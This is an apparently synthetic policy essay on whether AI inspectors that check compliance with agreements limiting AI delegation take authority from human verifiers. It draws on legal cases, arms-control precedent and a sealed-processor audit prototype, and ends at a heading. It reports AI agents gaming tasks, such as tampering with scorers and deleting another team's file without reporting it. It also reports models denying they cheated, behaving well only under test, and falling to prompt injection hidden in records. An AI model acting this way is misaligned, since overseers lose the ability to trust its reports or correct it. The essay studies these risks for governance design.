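# Whether AI Compliance Inspection Hands Human Verifiers' Authority to Machines

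## Agreements that limit what AI may decide, and why AI would inspect them

An agreement to limit delegation to AI would name certain decisions that people must make themselves. Most proposed rules on AI instead restrict the computing power that goes into a model or the dangerous things the model can do. The parties to an agreement on delegation would be rival companies or states, and each would want proof that the others were complying. Most of that proof is in internal records, which are too large for any human staff to read through and contain secrets that no party wants a competitor to see. Several authors therefore propose an AI inspector, a system that would read a party's records and report whether the party has kept the agreement.

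Political interest in such limits grew in the second half of 2026. In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support international work on technical and political tools that would let governments "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They argued that the companies may be close to automating AI research, and that competition keeps any one of them from slowing down alone.

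On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a committee of the House of Commons that nations should rally behind the principle that humans always keep control of AI systems. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails that Britain hopes to turn into a "Manchester Compact" during its presidency of the G20 in 2027. One is that independent experts can check how developers manage the risks. Byrne, the member of parliament who had raised the subject, writes in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026) that Burnham pictured these experts "potentially embedded within the AI labs". Burnham seems to have had people in mind, but neither the principle nor the guardrail specifies who, or what, would read the developers' records.

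### A rule about who decides

Canada already has a domestic rule of this type. A Treasury Board directive requires a human to make the final decision when federal institutions use automated systems at the two highest levels of impact (*Law at the Speed of AI*, 2026). An international rule could similarly require a named person at each AI developer to actually decide on, and not merely sign, each large training run and each deployment. A training run is the computation that produces a model, and a deployment puts the model to work, inside the company or for customers. A workable threshold for "large" is thousands of high-end AI chips running for several months, which comes from *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper for the research institute RAND by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025).

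For now, people make these approvals. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), written for the safety organisation Apollo Research, divides AI development into execution, review and decision-making, and finds that decision-making is the least automated. Chief executives, chief scientists and safety committees still make go/no-go choices. The rule would therefore preserve an existing arrangement, but one under pressure as AI takes on more of the work. Anthropic estimates that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Pistillo and colleagues report that the companies expect AI agents to be developing their own successors, without human direction or approval, in 2027 or 2028. One worry is that a system with the wrong goals could steer its own development. Another is gradual disempowerment,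 in which people slowly lose influence through many handovers that each look sensible.

The difficult part of the rule is "and not merely sign". An inspector can check a signature in seconds, but a chief scientist might approve a run in two minutes, on a recommendation that AI agents drafted from test results that other agents summarised. Despite the genuine signature, this oversight would be nominal, meaning that a person formally approves the decision but lacks the time, information, skill or power to change it. Pistillo and colleagues argue that as AI output grows, reviewers will have to either rubber-stamp it or pass the review to more AI agents.

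Verification researchers have mostly worked on other kinds of questions. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, from the verification hardware firm Amodo, gives examples such as the claim that a set of chips is only running finished models and not training new ones. Baker and colleagues cover rules that can be stated as measurable properties of models, data and code, such as a rule that a developer tests its models for dangerous capabilities at regular intervals. Sensors and sealed hardware can help settle claims like these, but they can't show whether a person weighed a decision. Baker and colleagues mention one case close to the example, in which a company openly declares a deployment and hopes nobody notices that it lacked a required approval. That case concerns only whether an approval exists, and the rule in the example requires more. Evidence of a real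 decision would have to come from memos, messages and meeting notes, and from logs of what the AI agents recommended and what the approving person opened and read.

### Four jobs

Any regime for checking the rule has four jobs, and an AI inspector could take over one without the others. The first is to gather evidence, such as the approval file for a large training run and the messages and logs around it. The second is to make a finding, a report that a breach did or did not occur, with or without reasons. The third is to issue a verdict, the official decision on whether the party is in compliance. The fourth is to impose consequences if it is not, such as sanctions or export controls.

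A finding and a verdict may both be worded "this company broke the rule", but only the verdict is binding. In existing regimes, human verifiers issue the verdict. These are people whose job is to judge compliance, such as inspectors, judges or diplomats on a governing board.

Nuclear safeguards assign compliance checking and enforcement to different bodies. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks compliance and, as Baker and colleagues describe it, refers apparent breaches to states for enforcement, mainly by reporting to the UN Security Council. Their own study makes the same distinction and leaves enforcement out. But some of the devices they discuss would combine the two jobs. A chip that locks itself when it detects a forbidden computation makes a finding and imposes the consequence in one step, without a person giving a verdict in between. Baker and colleagues advise caution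 with such devices and suggest that several parties should have to approve any enforcement action.

An AI inspector would often only flag a record or event as a possible breach. For ambiguous signs, Baker and colleagues list increasingly burdensome responses: asking for clarification, opening a focused investigation, demanding more intrusive checks, demanding a temporary pause of the computing clusters, and imposing partial penalties. Each of these decisions affects a state or a company, and someone has to make it before there is a verdict.

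### Why machines would do the reading

The most obvious argument for AI inspectors is the volume of records. According to figures that Pistillo and colleagues collect from Anthropic, about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at the company at any one time in August 2026. Its automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week, and people review about 50. The flags amount to one or two in every thousand transcripts, so the weekly total is between 50 and 100 million. If each transcript took ten minutes to review, the flagged ones alone would occupy about 400 people full time, and all of them would occupy more than 200,000. Anthropic's monitors look for harmful behaviour by its own agents and are not part of any treaty, but an outside inspector who wanted to know how a decision was made would face much the same records.

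The argument may not apply to large training runs, because they are few and the approval file for one might be short enough for a person to read with care. Harack, Trager and colleagues make a similar distinction in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report from Oxford. They doubt that a human assessor can learn anything from a training data set or a finished model, which may run to petabytes, beyond what software tools already provide. They think people may contribute real insight when the object is much smaller, such as a plan for how a company will run a model. For the example rule, volume becomes a problem once the inspector has to go beyond the file to find out who wrote the recommendation and what it left out.

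Inspections also need to be fast. Physical inspections are labour-intensive and cannot provide continuous monitoring, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Companies already treat human steps as bottlenecks. Anthropic reports that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input, and companies would be just as impatient with an inspection that held up every deployment for weeks. Human inspectors could solve part of this problem if they were always on site. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) proposes full-time auditors inside selected companies, on the model of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has kept resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Resident auditors can watch daily operations and interview staff, but they could not read what 30,000 agents write.

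Hiring more staff does less to answer the argument from memory. Harack and colleagues point out that the parties can verifiably wipe a computer's memory after an inspection, but not a person's. An inspector who has read a rival's training methods will still know them afterwards. To limit that risk, they consider barring human assessors from working for any state or major AI company for some years after an inspection. The most extreme option, which they judge unworkable in most cases, is to have assessors live and work for years at sites cut off from outside networks. Harack and colleagues also consider letting assessors send out only one bit per judgment, compliant or not.

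States have accepted a milder arrangement before, when Microsoft and Huawei let them examine source code in tightly controlled rooms. A leading AI developer's records are probably more sensitive than that code. Harack and colleagues would still keep people in reserve, both to provide a final overall judgment and to step in when the automated checks suggest that something is wrong.

### Three ways to run a test

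Once a verifier has access to the records, Baker and colleagues see three ways to run the tests. The verifier can use fixed code, but the parties must specify every step in advance, which takes a great deal of foresight. Human auditors can instead test iteratively, designing each new test based on the last result, but every intermediate result they see may leak confidential information. AI auditors would also test iteratively, and the parties could erase their memory at the end.

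For the example rule, fixed code could confirm only that an approval exists, bears the right name and predates the run. Checking whether the named person actually decided anything requires judgment, so a person or an AI would have to do it.

Baker and colleagues add that auditors can be used to varying degrees, depending on how much information they receive. The amount can range from a single yes or no about compliance to as many intermediate results as they like. The parties could also agree on a fixed allowance in between, perhaps enough to identify the parts of a company's declaration that deserve a closer look. The amount of information affects authority as well as secrecy, because a human verifier who receives only a yes or no has nothing else to judge by.

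In July 2025 Baker and colleagues found it unclear when AI agents would be capable and reliable enough for this work. Their capability is less in doubt now. By November 2026 Claude was writing more than 90% of the code that Anthropic merged. Their reliability is still in doubt. Pistillo and colleagues report that standard tests recently failed to distinguish production models from models that researchers had deliberately trained to pursue the wrong goals. Scher proposes that AI systems screen all code at high-risk companies and pass only their findings to human inspectors. Scher says it would be difficult for the inspectors to be sure that the right review happens every time it should, and that the AI reviewer is competent, resists manipulation and is not trying to sabotage the inspection.

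Designs for AI inspection already exist. In *Agentic Witnessing* (2026), a language model answers true-or-false questions about an organisation's files from inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor that hides its data from the machine's owner and proves which program ran. Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* (2026), a set of proposals for using AI to help groups make and keep agreements, describes a broader role for a confidential auditor. Organisations A and B jointly hire an AI system and specify the questions it will answer about A. The auditor goes through all of A's data and asks for material that seems important and possibly missing. It then reports to both organisations its conclusions and how satisfied it is that it had good access and that nobody tried to distort the result. The auditor's servers delete A's data.

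Under the example rule, B might ask whether the named person saw the safety results before approving the run, and whether a refusal would have stopped it. Forethought rates the technology as difficult because the most useful versions may need to be very reliable and must withstand a party that doctors its own records, perhaps with AI. It suggests starting with legal, financial and supply-chain audits.

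Two other sketches in the same piece leave more to AI. In one, on public oversight of institutions, AI systems search an institution's internal data and flag the type and severity of irregularities. Most of the data "never needs human review", but the most important irregularities would still go to a person. In the other, AI adjudicators settle contract disputes and, where possible, carry out the remedy automatically, with human auditors and courts available on appeal. This design gives AI the verdict and the consequences as well as the finding. Forethought suggests it for contracts and platforms, where the stakes are usually lower than in a treaty between rival states.

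The objection to all these designs is that AI inspection itself delegates authority, because it lets a machine settle a question of compliance that inspectors, diplomats and judges have a duty to settle themselves. If they cannot review the finding on which they base their verdict, they will be approving a decision they did not make, which the rule forbids the companies to do.

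## What makes an inspection a delegation of authority

Human verifiers have long relied on evidence they could not check themselves. A nuclear inspector accepts a laboratory's analysis of a dust sample, and a judge accepts a breathalyser reading, but both still make the final decision. Human verifiers can likewise use an AI inspector's evidence without delegating their authority. There are at least three ways to test who decides whether a party has complied, and they often give different answers.

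### Three tests

Under the formal test, humans keep their authority if a human signs the decision. Most proposals pass, because an inspector, a board or a court still issues the verdict. But the chief scientist who approves a training run after two minutes also passes, and the example rule is meant to exclude that kind of approval.

The counterfactual test is whether the verdict would have differed if the human verifier had disagreed with the machine. This requires that the verifier have the power to depart from the machine's finding and be willing to use it. The treaty shows whether the verifier has that power, but willingness is harder to establish. If a board confirms 198 of 200 findings, the AI inspector may have been right 198 times, or the members may have stopped checking the findings. The voting record would be the same in either case. A seeded test, in which someone plants findings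 known to be wrong and counts how many the board rejects, could distinguish between these explanations. If the board confirms 19 out of 20 planted errors, it is approving findings regardless of whether they are correct.

The board may also be less likely to review findings of no breach than findings of breach. An accused state will protest, so the board has to discuss the accusation. Nobody protests against a finding of no breach, so the board may never discuss it. The machine could then be the one deciding that a state has complied, even if people still decide every accusation.

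The information test is whether the human verifier could have used what the inspector showed to reach a different conclusion. A diplomat who receives only the word "breach" can vote against the finding only out of general distrust of the machine or for political reasons. If the report quotes the messages in which the chief scientist discussed the safety results, the diplomat can read them and form an opinion, although the machine chose which messages to quote.

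A design can pass either of the last two tests and fail the other. A board that sees only a single bit has the power to decide but almost no information on which to base its decision. If a treaty imposes the penalty automatically, an observer can read every record and still have no say in the outcome. The table applies all three tests to four designs.

| Design | Formal test | Counterfactual test | Information test |
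|---|---|---|---|
| A chip locks itself when it detects a forbidden computation | Fails: nobody signs | Fails: the penalty comes before any person can object | Fails |
| The inspector reports "breach" or "no breach" and a board votes | Passes | Passes only if the board would reject some findings | Fails |
| The inspector reports a finding with reasons and extracts, and a board votes | Passes | Depends on whether members use the reasons | Passes in part: the machine chose the extracts |
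| The inspector flags records and a person reads the whole file | Passes | Passes for flagged cases only | Passes for flagged cases only |

### Facts, advice and decisions in American law

Courts faced this problem long before anyone proposed AI inspectors, because public bodies sometimes hand off decisions that a legislature assigned to them. An influential American ruling is the D.C. Circuit's *US Telecom Assn, et al v. FCC, et al* (2004), usually called USTA v. FCC.

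The Telecommunications Act of 1996 made the established local telephone companies share parts of their networks with new competitors. Congress told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to determine which parts, and to consider whether competitors would be impaired without them. The same court had already faulted the FCC for ordering access everywhere regardless of conditions in particular markets. So in 2003 the FCC made a provisional national finding about switches, the equipment that routes calls, and authorised state regulatory commissions to make exceptions.

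The FCC described the states' role as fact-finding. Some of their instructions were mechanical, such as ending the obligation in any market with at least three competitors besides the established company. But the states had almost unlimited discretion to define the market, which affected how many competitors they counted. In markets with too few competitors, the states were to judge whether competition was feasible anyway. A company that lost could ask the FCC for a ruling but had no assurance of when or whether it would get one. The court struck the arrangement down as an unlawful delegation.

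The D.C. Circuit recognised three legitimate roles for outsiders. An agency may make its permission depend on another body's approval. For example, the superintendent of a federal seashore could require drivers to hold a permit from the neighbouring town. An agency may also use an outside body to gather facts, as when a federal certifying agency hired a contractor to survey treatment centres but kept the certification decision. It may also take advice if it makes the final decision itself. It may not "merely rubber-stamp decisions made by others", and vaguely claiming final authority does not make an unlawful delegation lawful.

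An AI inspector that reports when the chief scientist opened the safety results and when the approval went out is doing the contractor's job. If it reports that the scientist did not really decide, its role is closer to that of the state commissions, because it has applied a general standard to particular circumstances and had to settle what "decide" means. Both statements could appear in the same finding, so the drafters of an agreement could ask the inspector for the times without asking it whether they amount to a breach.

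The court also presumed that an agency may delegate to its own subordinates, because the agency remains responsible. It refused to presume this for outsiders, because delegating to them blurs accountability and invites policy drift, in which the outsider pursues its own goals. An AI inspector is hard to classify as either. An inspectorate that owns the system, runs it and can switch it off might reasonably call it a subordinate. But unlike a human subordinate, the system cannot lose a job or explain a decision under oath, and drift is a serious worry if the underlying model comes from one of the companies under inspection.

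The ruling may require less of a reviewer than its language implies. *When and Why Agencies Must Decide for Themselves* (Stephenson, 2021) suggests that the FCC's scheme might have been lawful if the states had sent in reports with recommendations, even if the FCC had then accepted most or all of them. Each acceptance would have been an explicit decision that the parties could challenge. By that standard, a governing board could confirm nearly every AI finding and keep its authority, if it actually made each decision. Stephenson, who clerked for the judge who wrote the opinion, concedes that the opinion gives no clear test for recognising a rubber stamp or for when reliance on someone else's facts becomes delegation.

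Stephenson also notes that the court gave no weight to expertise, although the FCC had argued that the states knew their local markets better. He defends this by arguing that stopping agencies from handing off their responsibilities may justify somewhat less accurate decisions. A treaty body would face the same tradeoff if its AI inspector were more accurate than its members. The wording of the statute or treaty may also matter. Stephenson contrasts the FCC's duty to determine impairment itself with a 1977 case about unemployment benefits, in which the Supreme Court allowed the states a say. The statute in that case required only that someone determine eligibility under "standards prescribed by the Secretary". Similarly, a treaty under which the board "shall determine" compliance would leave less room for a machine than one under which the board sets the standards.

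In June 2025 the Supreme Court relied on the difference between advising and deciding when it rejected, by six votes to three, a constitutional challenge to a fund that the FCC finances through contributions from telecommunications companies. The challengers invoked, among other things, the private nondelegation doctrine, which the Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. Consumers’ Research* describes as restricting private actors' ability to exercise congressional power. According to SCOTUSblog's *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers’ Research* (2025), the Court held that the FCC had retained all decision-making authority and used the private company that helps administer the fund only for non-binding advice.

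### When a score counts as the decision

European judges have been more willing to look beyond the body that formally decides. Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA judgment, the EU's Court of Justice had to determine which of several steps was the decision.

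SCHUFA is a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and passes the scores to lenders. A lender refused a loan to a woman, whom the court calls OQ, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA for her data and asked it to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and that its partners made the decisions.

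The CJEU held that calculating the score is itself a decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". The CJEU also reasoned that treating the score as mere preparation would leave a gap. SCHUFA would not have to explain its reasoning, because it would have made no decision, and the bank generally lacks the information to explain it.

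The almost automatic refusals fail the counterfactual test, and the bank's ignorance means it fails the information test. An AI inspector could lead to both failures. Suppose a governing board declares a company in breach, and the company asks why. The inspector's operator replies that it only supplies findings. The board replies that the records never left the sealed processor and that the inspector's memory of them is gone. Erasure is one of the main reasons rival parties might want an AI inspector, but here it leaves nobody able to give reasons for the decision. The comparison is only an analogy, since Article 22 protects individuals, not companies or states.

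The American and European approaches differ on a board that agrees with its adviser nearly every time. On Stephenson's reading of USTA, an explicit decision in each case may be enough to keep the authority with the board. On the reasoning in SCHUFA, near-universal agreement is evidence that the adviser has already decided. The American court cancelled the delegation, whereas the European court applied a prohibition on automated decisions to the score. That prohibition has exceptions for decisions that a contract makes necessary, that the person explicitly consents to, or that a law authorises with suitable safeguards. The safeguards include at least a right to human intervention, to state one's view and to contest the result.

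American law also permits delegation to outsiders when Congress authorises it. States that wrote an AI inspector into a treaty would be giving this kind of authorisation, so neither ruling supports a general ban on AI inspectors. The rulings do count against handing over a decision and calling it technical assistance.

Later European decisions have applied SCHUFA to simpler cases. datenschutz notizen's *Automated Credit Scoring Under Scrutiny in Europe* describes one from Austria in September 2025. A consumer applied online to an energy supplier, which confirmed the application and then rejected it within about a minute. The Austrian data protection authority reconstructed the process and found that no person was involved in the rejection. It barred the scoring company KSV1870 from calculating and transmitting the complainant's scores for automated decisions without consent. Process records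 were enough to decide that case, as they might be under the example rule, but showing that no person took part is easier than showing that a person took part without deciding.

The boundary is still unsettled. A legal commentary on Mondaq raises the question of what "draws strongly" means in practice and argues that relevant human intervention removes a case from the rule. Mike (2026), in *Another View on Article 22 GDPR*, argues that explainable AI is essential to the transparency Article 22 requires, but that explanations are not sufficient without genuine human oversight and rights to challenge. The paper also treats some flags as significant in themselves, distinguishing a single failure to be selected from flagging that changes someone's standing within a system and so affects later opportunities. An AI inspector's flag could have that effect if it put a company on a list for closer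 inspection and every later approval then took longer.

### Turning the rule on the inspectorate

An investigator can apply the example rule's demand for a real decision to the board that enforces the rule. The investigator would look in the board's own messages and access logs for evidence of who decided that the company was in breach, what that person opened and read, what the AI inspector had recommended, and whether a refusal would have changed the verdict.

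The strong version of the objection is that the regime defeats its own purpose, because the parties would have agreed to keep people in charge of AI and then let an AI system decide whether they had. The same definition of "actually decide" has to apply to board members and chief scientists. If a board member who relies on a finding he cannot review still counts as deciding, so does a chief scientist who relies on a recommendation she cannot review. If the scientist does not count, the board violates the principle with every finding it confirms.

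Unlike a training run, a compliance finding does not create a new AI system, but that is only a weak reason to hold the inspectorate to a lower standard. An inspector with the wrong goals could still steer AI development by passing the runs it favoured and obstructing the rest. It would also read every developer's records, which no company's own agents can do.

The strong version is more vulnerable on the number of decisions involved. The inspectorate has to read millions of records but might issue only a handful of verdicts of breach in a year. Board members could spend weeks on each verdict, question the people involved and demand to see the underlying messages, so they could meet a strict definition of deciding in those cases. They could not meet it for the mass of clean findings, where the matter would normally end once the inspector reported nothing. Even so, people might keep more decisions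 with an agreement than without one, because companies would otherwise be free to leave all their approvals to AI.

The weak version of the objection is that some judgment moves to the machine, and that how much depends on the design. This is hard to dispute, since even an inspector that only flags records determines which ones no person will read. It is no reason to reject AI inspection, but it means the parties should specify which questions the machine will decide and which they will decide themselves. Defenders of AI inspection have several replies to the strong version, most of which are more convincing as arguments that only some authority moves than as arguments that none does.

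### States already delegate inspection to people

States have let others inspect on their behalf for decades. *Who Watches?* (Chennery, Rakhmatulla et al., 2026) examines 99 mechanisms for verifying compliance in 31 arms control agreements, using Uppsala University data from 1959 to 2015. In multilateral agreements, the parties themselves carried out 53% of the mechanisms, a body created by the treaty 26%, and an existing outside body 21%. If handing a compliance question to someone else were illegitimate in itself, nearly half of the multilateral mechanisms would be too.

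The same data show how reluctant states are to delegate inspection. In bilateral agreements, the parties inspected each other in 58 of 61 mechanisms. Across all 99 mechanisms, they did the inspecting themselves about four times out of five. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026), which uses the same database but counts 33 treaties in it, describes the arrangement under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. Thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years, and Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. This arrangement, in which each side sent its own people, would be the nearest precedent for an AI agreement between two rival powers.

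Delegation is more common where accusations are politically sensitive. Chennery and colleagues find that institutional bodies ran 9 of the 13 mechanisms for challenge verification, which deals with suspected breaches, but only 21% of mechanisms overall. Andersson Sundén and colleagues suggest that findings from a neutral secretariat are harder to dismiss as politically motivated, which may partly explain the difference. For AI, they propose that anomalies in computing activity should trigger an inspection automatically. This would deliberately take the decision to inspect away from governments, because states have tended not to demand challenge inspections when the suspect has a powerful patron.

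The precedent also concerns human inspectors. Their employers can question them about how they reached a conclusion, and they can refuse an order or resign in protest. An AI inspector has a different advantage. Unlike a treaty body's staff, it can be run on the same case a thousand times with small changes to see when its answer shifts. The Uppsala data therefore support delegating inspection in general but do not show whether a machine is a suitable delegate.

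### A narrow task that the parties can withdraw

AI design researchers distinguish several degrees of independence. A tool performs functions that its makers fixed in advance, while a fully autonomous system pursues its own goals over long periods. Supervised delegation falls between the two. The system uses its own judgment to carry out an assigned task but has no goals beyond that task. It does not act outside its instructions, even when doing so would benefit the person it works for, and people continue to monitor and correct it.

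An AI inspector could fit this description. The parties would give it a list of questions about one set of approvals, let it read the records, take its report and erase its memory. The inspector would have no standing power to open investigations or rewrite its questions. The parties would hand over much less authority than if they made an AI system the permanent guardian of the agreement.

An inspector with a narrow task still has delegated authority, because it settles the questions on its list. The limits on its task also mean that if it came across an undeclared weapons project while checking approvals, it would have to ignore it, unless the parties had agreed beforehand what it should do. Supervision is difficult because the people who are supposed to correct the inspector's mistakes may not be allowed to see the records it checked. The inspector's principals would also be rivals who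 want different answers, so "doing what its principal intends" has no clear meaning until they have agreed on the questions and how to interpret them.

The right to withdraw the task may also lose its value. If the treaty body has dismissed its human inspectors, or never hired any, switching off the AI inspector would leave it with no inspection at all. Its board would probably tolerate considerable doubt about the AI inspector before withdrawing the task.

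### An inspector that would warn of the danger

A more optimistic reply assumes that the AI inspector is intent-aligned, meaning that it tries to do what the people it serves want. Board members could ask such an inspector whether they still controlled the regime, and what would happen if they relied on the inspector for another five years. If it foresaw that they would lose control, it would tell them. They would then change the arrangement, since people who hold power rarely want to lose it.

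Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) give a reason to doubt this in *Position*. They argue that economies and states serve people partly because they depend on people to function, and that this dependence shrinks as AI replaces human labour and thought. David Duvenaud, a co-author, argued in a 2025 interview with Wiblin that humans could lose control even if AI systems faithfully followed their operators' goals. Today, a government that wants a false inspection report needs inspectors, analysts and translators to go along with it, and any of them may refuse or talk to the press. An obedient AI inspector would take those people out of the process, and its warnings would go to its operator, who might be causing the harm.

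Defenders of the disempowerment argument add that the adviser may serve an institution instead of the people in it, and that even heads of government often act as their institutions require. They also expect anyone who stops to take advice to fall behind competitors. Suppose that two groups compete and only the more powerful one survives. One group lets its AI systems do whatever makes it strongest. The other does the same but requires that its people stay in charge, which slows it down. The first group wins, but its people no longer run it, even though the AI systems on both sides did what they were told throughout.

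The competition argument applies less directly to an inspectorate, which has no rival to replace it. Companies would press it for quick findings, but an agreement binds all of them, so a slow inspection need not disadvantage any one of them. States that can agree to limit what AI decides could also agree to wait a month for findings. The argument about obedience is harder to answer, because it depends on who operates the inspector rather than how fast it works.

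*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* counters in general terms that a gradual loss of control leaves time to understand the problem and respond, with help from powerful AI, and that everyone would have a strong incentive to act if everyone were losing power. For an inspectorate, this depends on whether the loss is visible. A board that confirms every finding could look the same after it stops examining the findings as it did before.

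### Who inspects the inspector

A board that cannot read the records needs grounds for trusting the inspector. If those grounds come from a second AI system, the board needs grounds for trusting that system too. This chain has to end somewhere, and if it ends with a machine that no person can assess, the strong objection seems to apply to that machine as well.

Adding machines can reduce errors. Two inspectors that each miss 10% of breaches will together miss only 1% if their errors are independent. If they are copies of the same model, they may make the same mistakes, in which case the second adds almost nothing. Rival parties could each build an inspector and send people only the cases where the two disagree, which would also leave fewer cases for human judgment. But those people would never see a breach that both inspectors missed.

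Human inspectorates face the same regress. They end it by having superiors review inspectors' qualifications and past performance and having courts hear complaints, not by having someone repeat all the work. People could likewise end the regress for an AI inspector by answering narrower questions than the inspector does: whether the approved program ran, whether it had access to all the files, how many planted breaches it found, and how many false alarms it raised. A board can answer these without seeing a company's secrets if its experts write the planted cases themselves.

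This stopping point has two weaknesses. Experts can plant only the kinds of breach they have thought of, and a capable system might recognise a test and behave well until the test ends. The recent test failures that Pistillo and colleagues report make this second possibility hard to dismiss.

Where such checks work, the board has authority over the method of inspection, because it can reject an inspector that performs badly and choose another. But it has still not decided whether a particular company broke the rule. If the company disputes the finding, the board can cite the inspector's success rate, which is a reason to believe the finding but does not explain what the company did wrong.

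## How an AI inspector gets from an agreed rule to a finding

A prototype from 2026, the "auditor in a box", carries out an inspection of this kind from start to finish. Its designers wanted to replace a trusted human intermediary with a language model that two parties who distrust each other can both examine. The parties agree on what the model will do, and a sealed processor runs it on data that only one of them may see, then returns a short answer. The example rule, that a named person must actually decide on each large training run, is harder than anything the designers have tried. Applying the prototype to this rule shows which choices people can make in advance and which they leave to the model.

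### The signed plan and the sealed processor

The parties first write a plan that lists the input data, the steps the computer will carry out and the output it may release. Each step is either a short piece of code or a prompt for a specified open-weight model, meaning one whose parameters anyone can download and test. One party drafts the plan and the other edits it. Both then sign it, including every prompt and line of code.

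The plan runs in a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor that hides its data even from the machine's owner. When the program starts, the hardware computes and signs a fingerprint of it to prove which program is running. A party in another country can compare this with the fingerprint of the program it approved, a check known as remote attestation. Changing a single line of code would change the fingerprint. The parties encrypt their data so that only the program inside can decrypt it.

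In the designers' demonstration, a user uploads her chat messages, and an AI company may ask only what share of them concerns work. A model first checks that the company's question falls within the agreed scope. A model then sorts the messages, and code removes personal details and suppresses any group smaller than three. The company receives only the totals.

For the example rule, suppose developer A has agreed to let its rival B check its approvals. The plan's inputs would be A's approval files, messages and access logs for the past quarter. Code would check that each large run has an approval with the right name and date. The model would then read the surrounding records and assess whether the named person actually made the decision. More code would then reduce the model's answer to one bit per run, breach or no breach, so that nothing else about A could reach B even if the model's output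 contained it.

Attestation proves that the agreed program ran, but not that the model's answer is right or that A handed over all its records. Attackers have also extracted secrets from sealed processors by measuring side effects such as timing, and the designers accept that two rival states would need to examine the hardware far more closely than two friendly companies would. The prototype is far from ready for treaty use. Anyone can sign in as both demonstration parties and see each side's data, and no determined opponent has yet tried to break it.

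### Writing "actually decide" as a prompt

The checks on names and dates need no interpretation, but the model needs a prompt that explains what counts as deciding. The prompt could be "Did the named person read the safety results before approving, and could that person have refused?" or "Do the records show that the named person weighed the risks independently of the recommendation?"

These two prompts can lead to opposite answers about the same approval. A chief scientist who spends forty minutes with the safety results and then approves without comment satisfies the prompt about reading, but leaves no trace of weighing anything. Another scientist never opens the results, but argues for an hour by message with the head of safety about a two-page summary that AI agents wrote. That approval satisfies the prompt about weighing and fails the one about reading. Both prompts are reasonable versions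 of the rule, and its wording doesn't dictate either one.

The drafters also have to decide what the model should conclude when the records don't show whether anyone made a real decision. Senior people settle many things in conversation, so a real decision may leave little in writing. If the prompt requires evidence of a decision to pass an approval, the model will flag people who made one but didn't write it down. If it requires evidence that no decision took place to flag an approval, almost every nominal approval will pass, because few people write down that they approved something without reading it.

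Negotiators often choose a vague phrase because they disagree about what it should mean. They can sign a treaty that requires a person to "actually decide" and postpone the argument until a case arises. With a plan, they must either agree on a definition before they sign or give the model the vague phrase and let it apply its own definition. Having to write a prompt could therefore leave more of the judgment to people than an ordinary treaty would, if they settle the meaning during the negotiation. The prototype's designers recognise that this is difficult. They want tools that show both parties how a draft prompt performs on new data, but they have built only part of them.

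### Choosing the model

The prototype uses an open-weight model so that both sides can examine it. As of December 2026, requiring open weights excludes the models that cheat least. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the AI security company Gray Swan, reports the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%.

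In *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, Faisal (2026) reports that the four open-weight models cheated in 16.6% to 44.1% of runs, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1%. Two other closed models cheated more often than any of the open-weight ones, Grok 4.7 in 50.9% of runs and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The margins of error are wide, ranging from 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5. Gray Swan counts it as cheating when an agent tampers with the scorer, reaches a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crosses a boundary it should respect. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using and finished without filing a report.

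An inspector could cheat by reading a tenth of A's messages and answering as if it had read them all. Attestation would not expose this, because the agreed program would still have run. Asking the inspector would not reliably expose it either. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic on cybersecurity tasks. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most would not admit to cheating when asked. CyberScoop quotes the institute's conclusion that detecting cheating "will likely require robust monitoring methods". Code in the plan could at least record which files the model opened.

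None of these tests involved inspections, and a model in a sealed processor has fewer shortcuts than an agent with free access to a company's systems, so the percentages don't predict how often an inspector would cheat. But the ranking complicates the choice of model, because the seven models that cheated least all come from OpenAI and Anthropic, which any such agreement would have to cover. A developer's rivals would be reluctant to accept an inspector it had trained, and the developer would be reluctant to let them examine the model.

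Openness also helps a company that wants to deceive the inspector. The company can hide instructions to the model in its own records (prompt injection) and rehearse on an identical copy until the attack works. Gray Swan tested prompt injection too. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian account of the results, puts the chance that at least one of 15 different attacks succeeds at 94.3% for Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL and 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, compared with 2.3% for the closed Gemini 4 Argon.

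The prototype's designers suggest two defences. Each party could place its own filter in front of the model to catch hidden instructions, and keep the filter secret so that the other side cannot practise against it. The plan could also authorise several models and draw one at random for each inspection, so that an attack would have to work on all of them. The draw is fair only if the models would judge an honest company in much the same way.

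### The threshold for a flag

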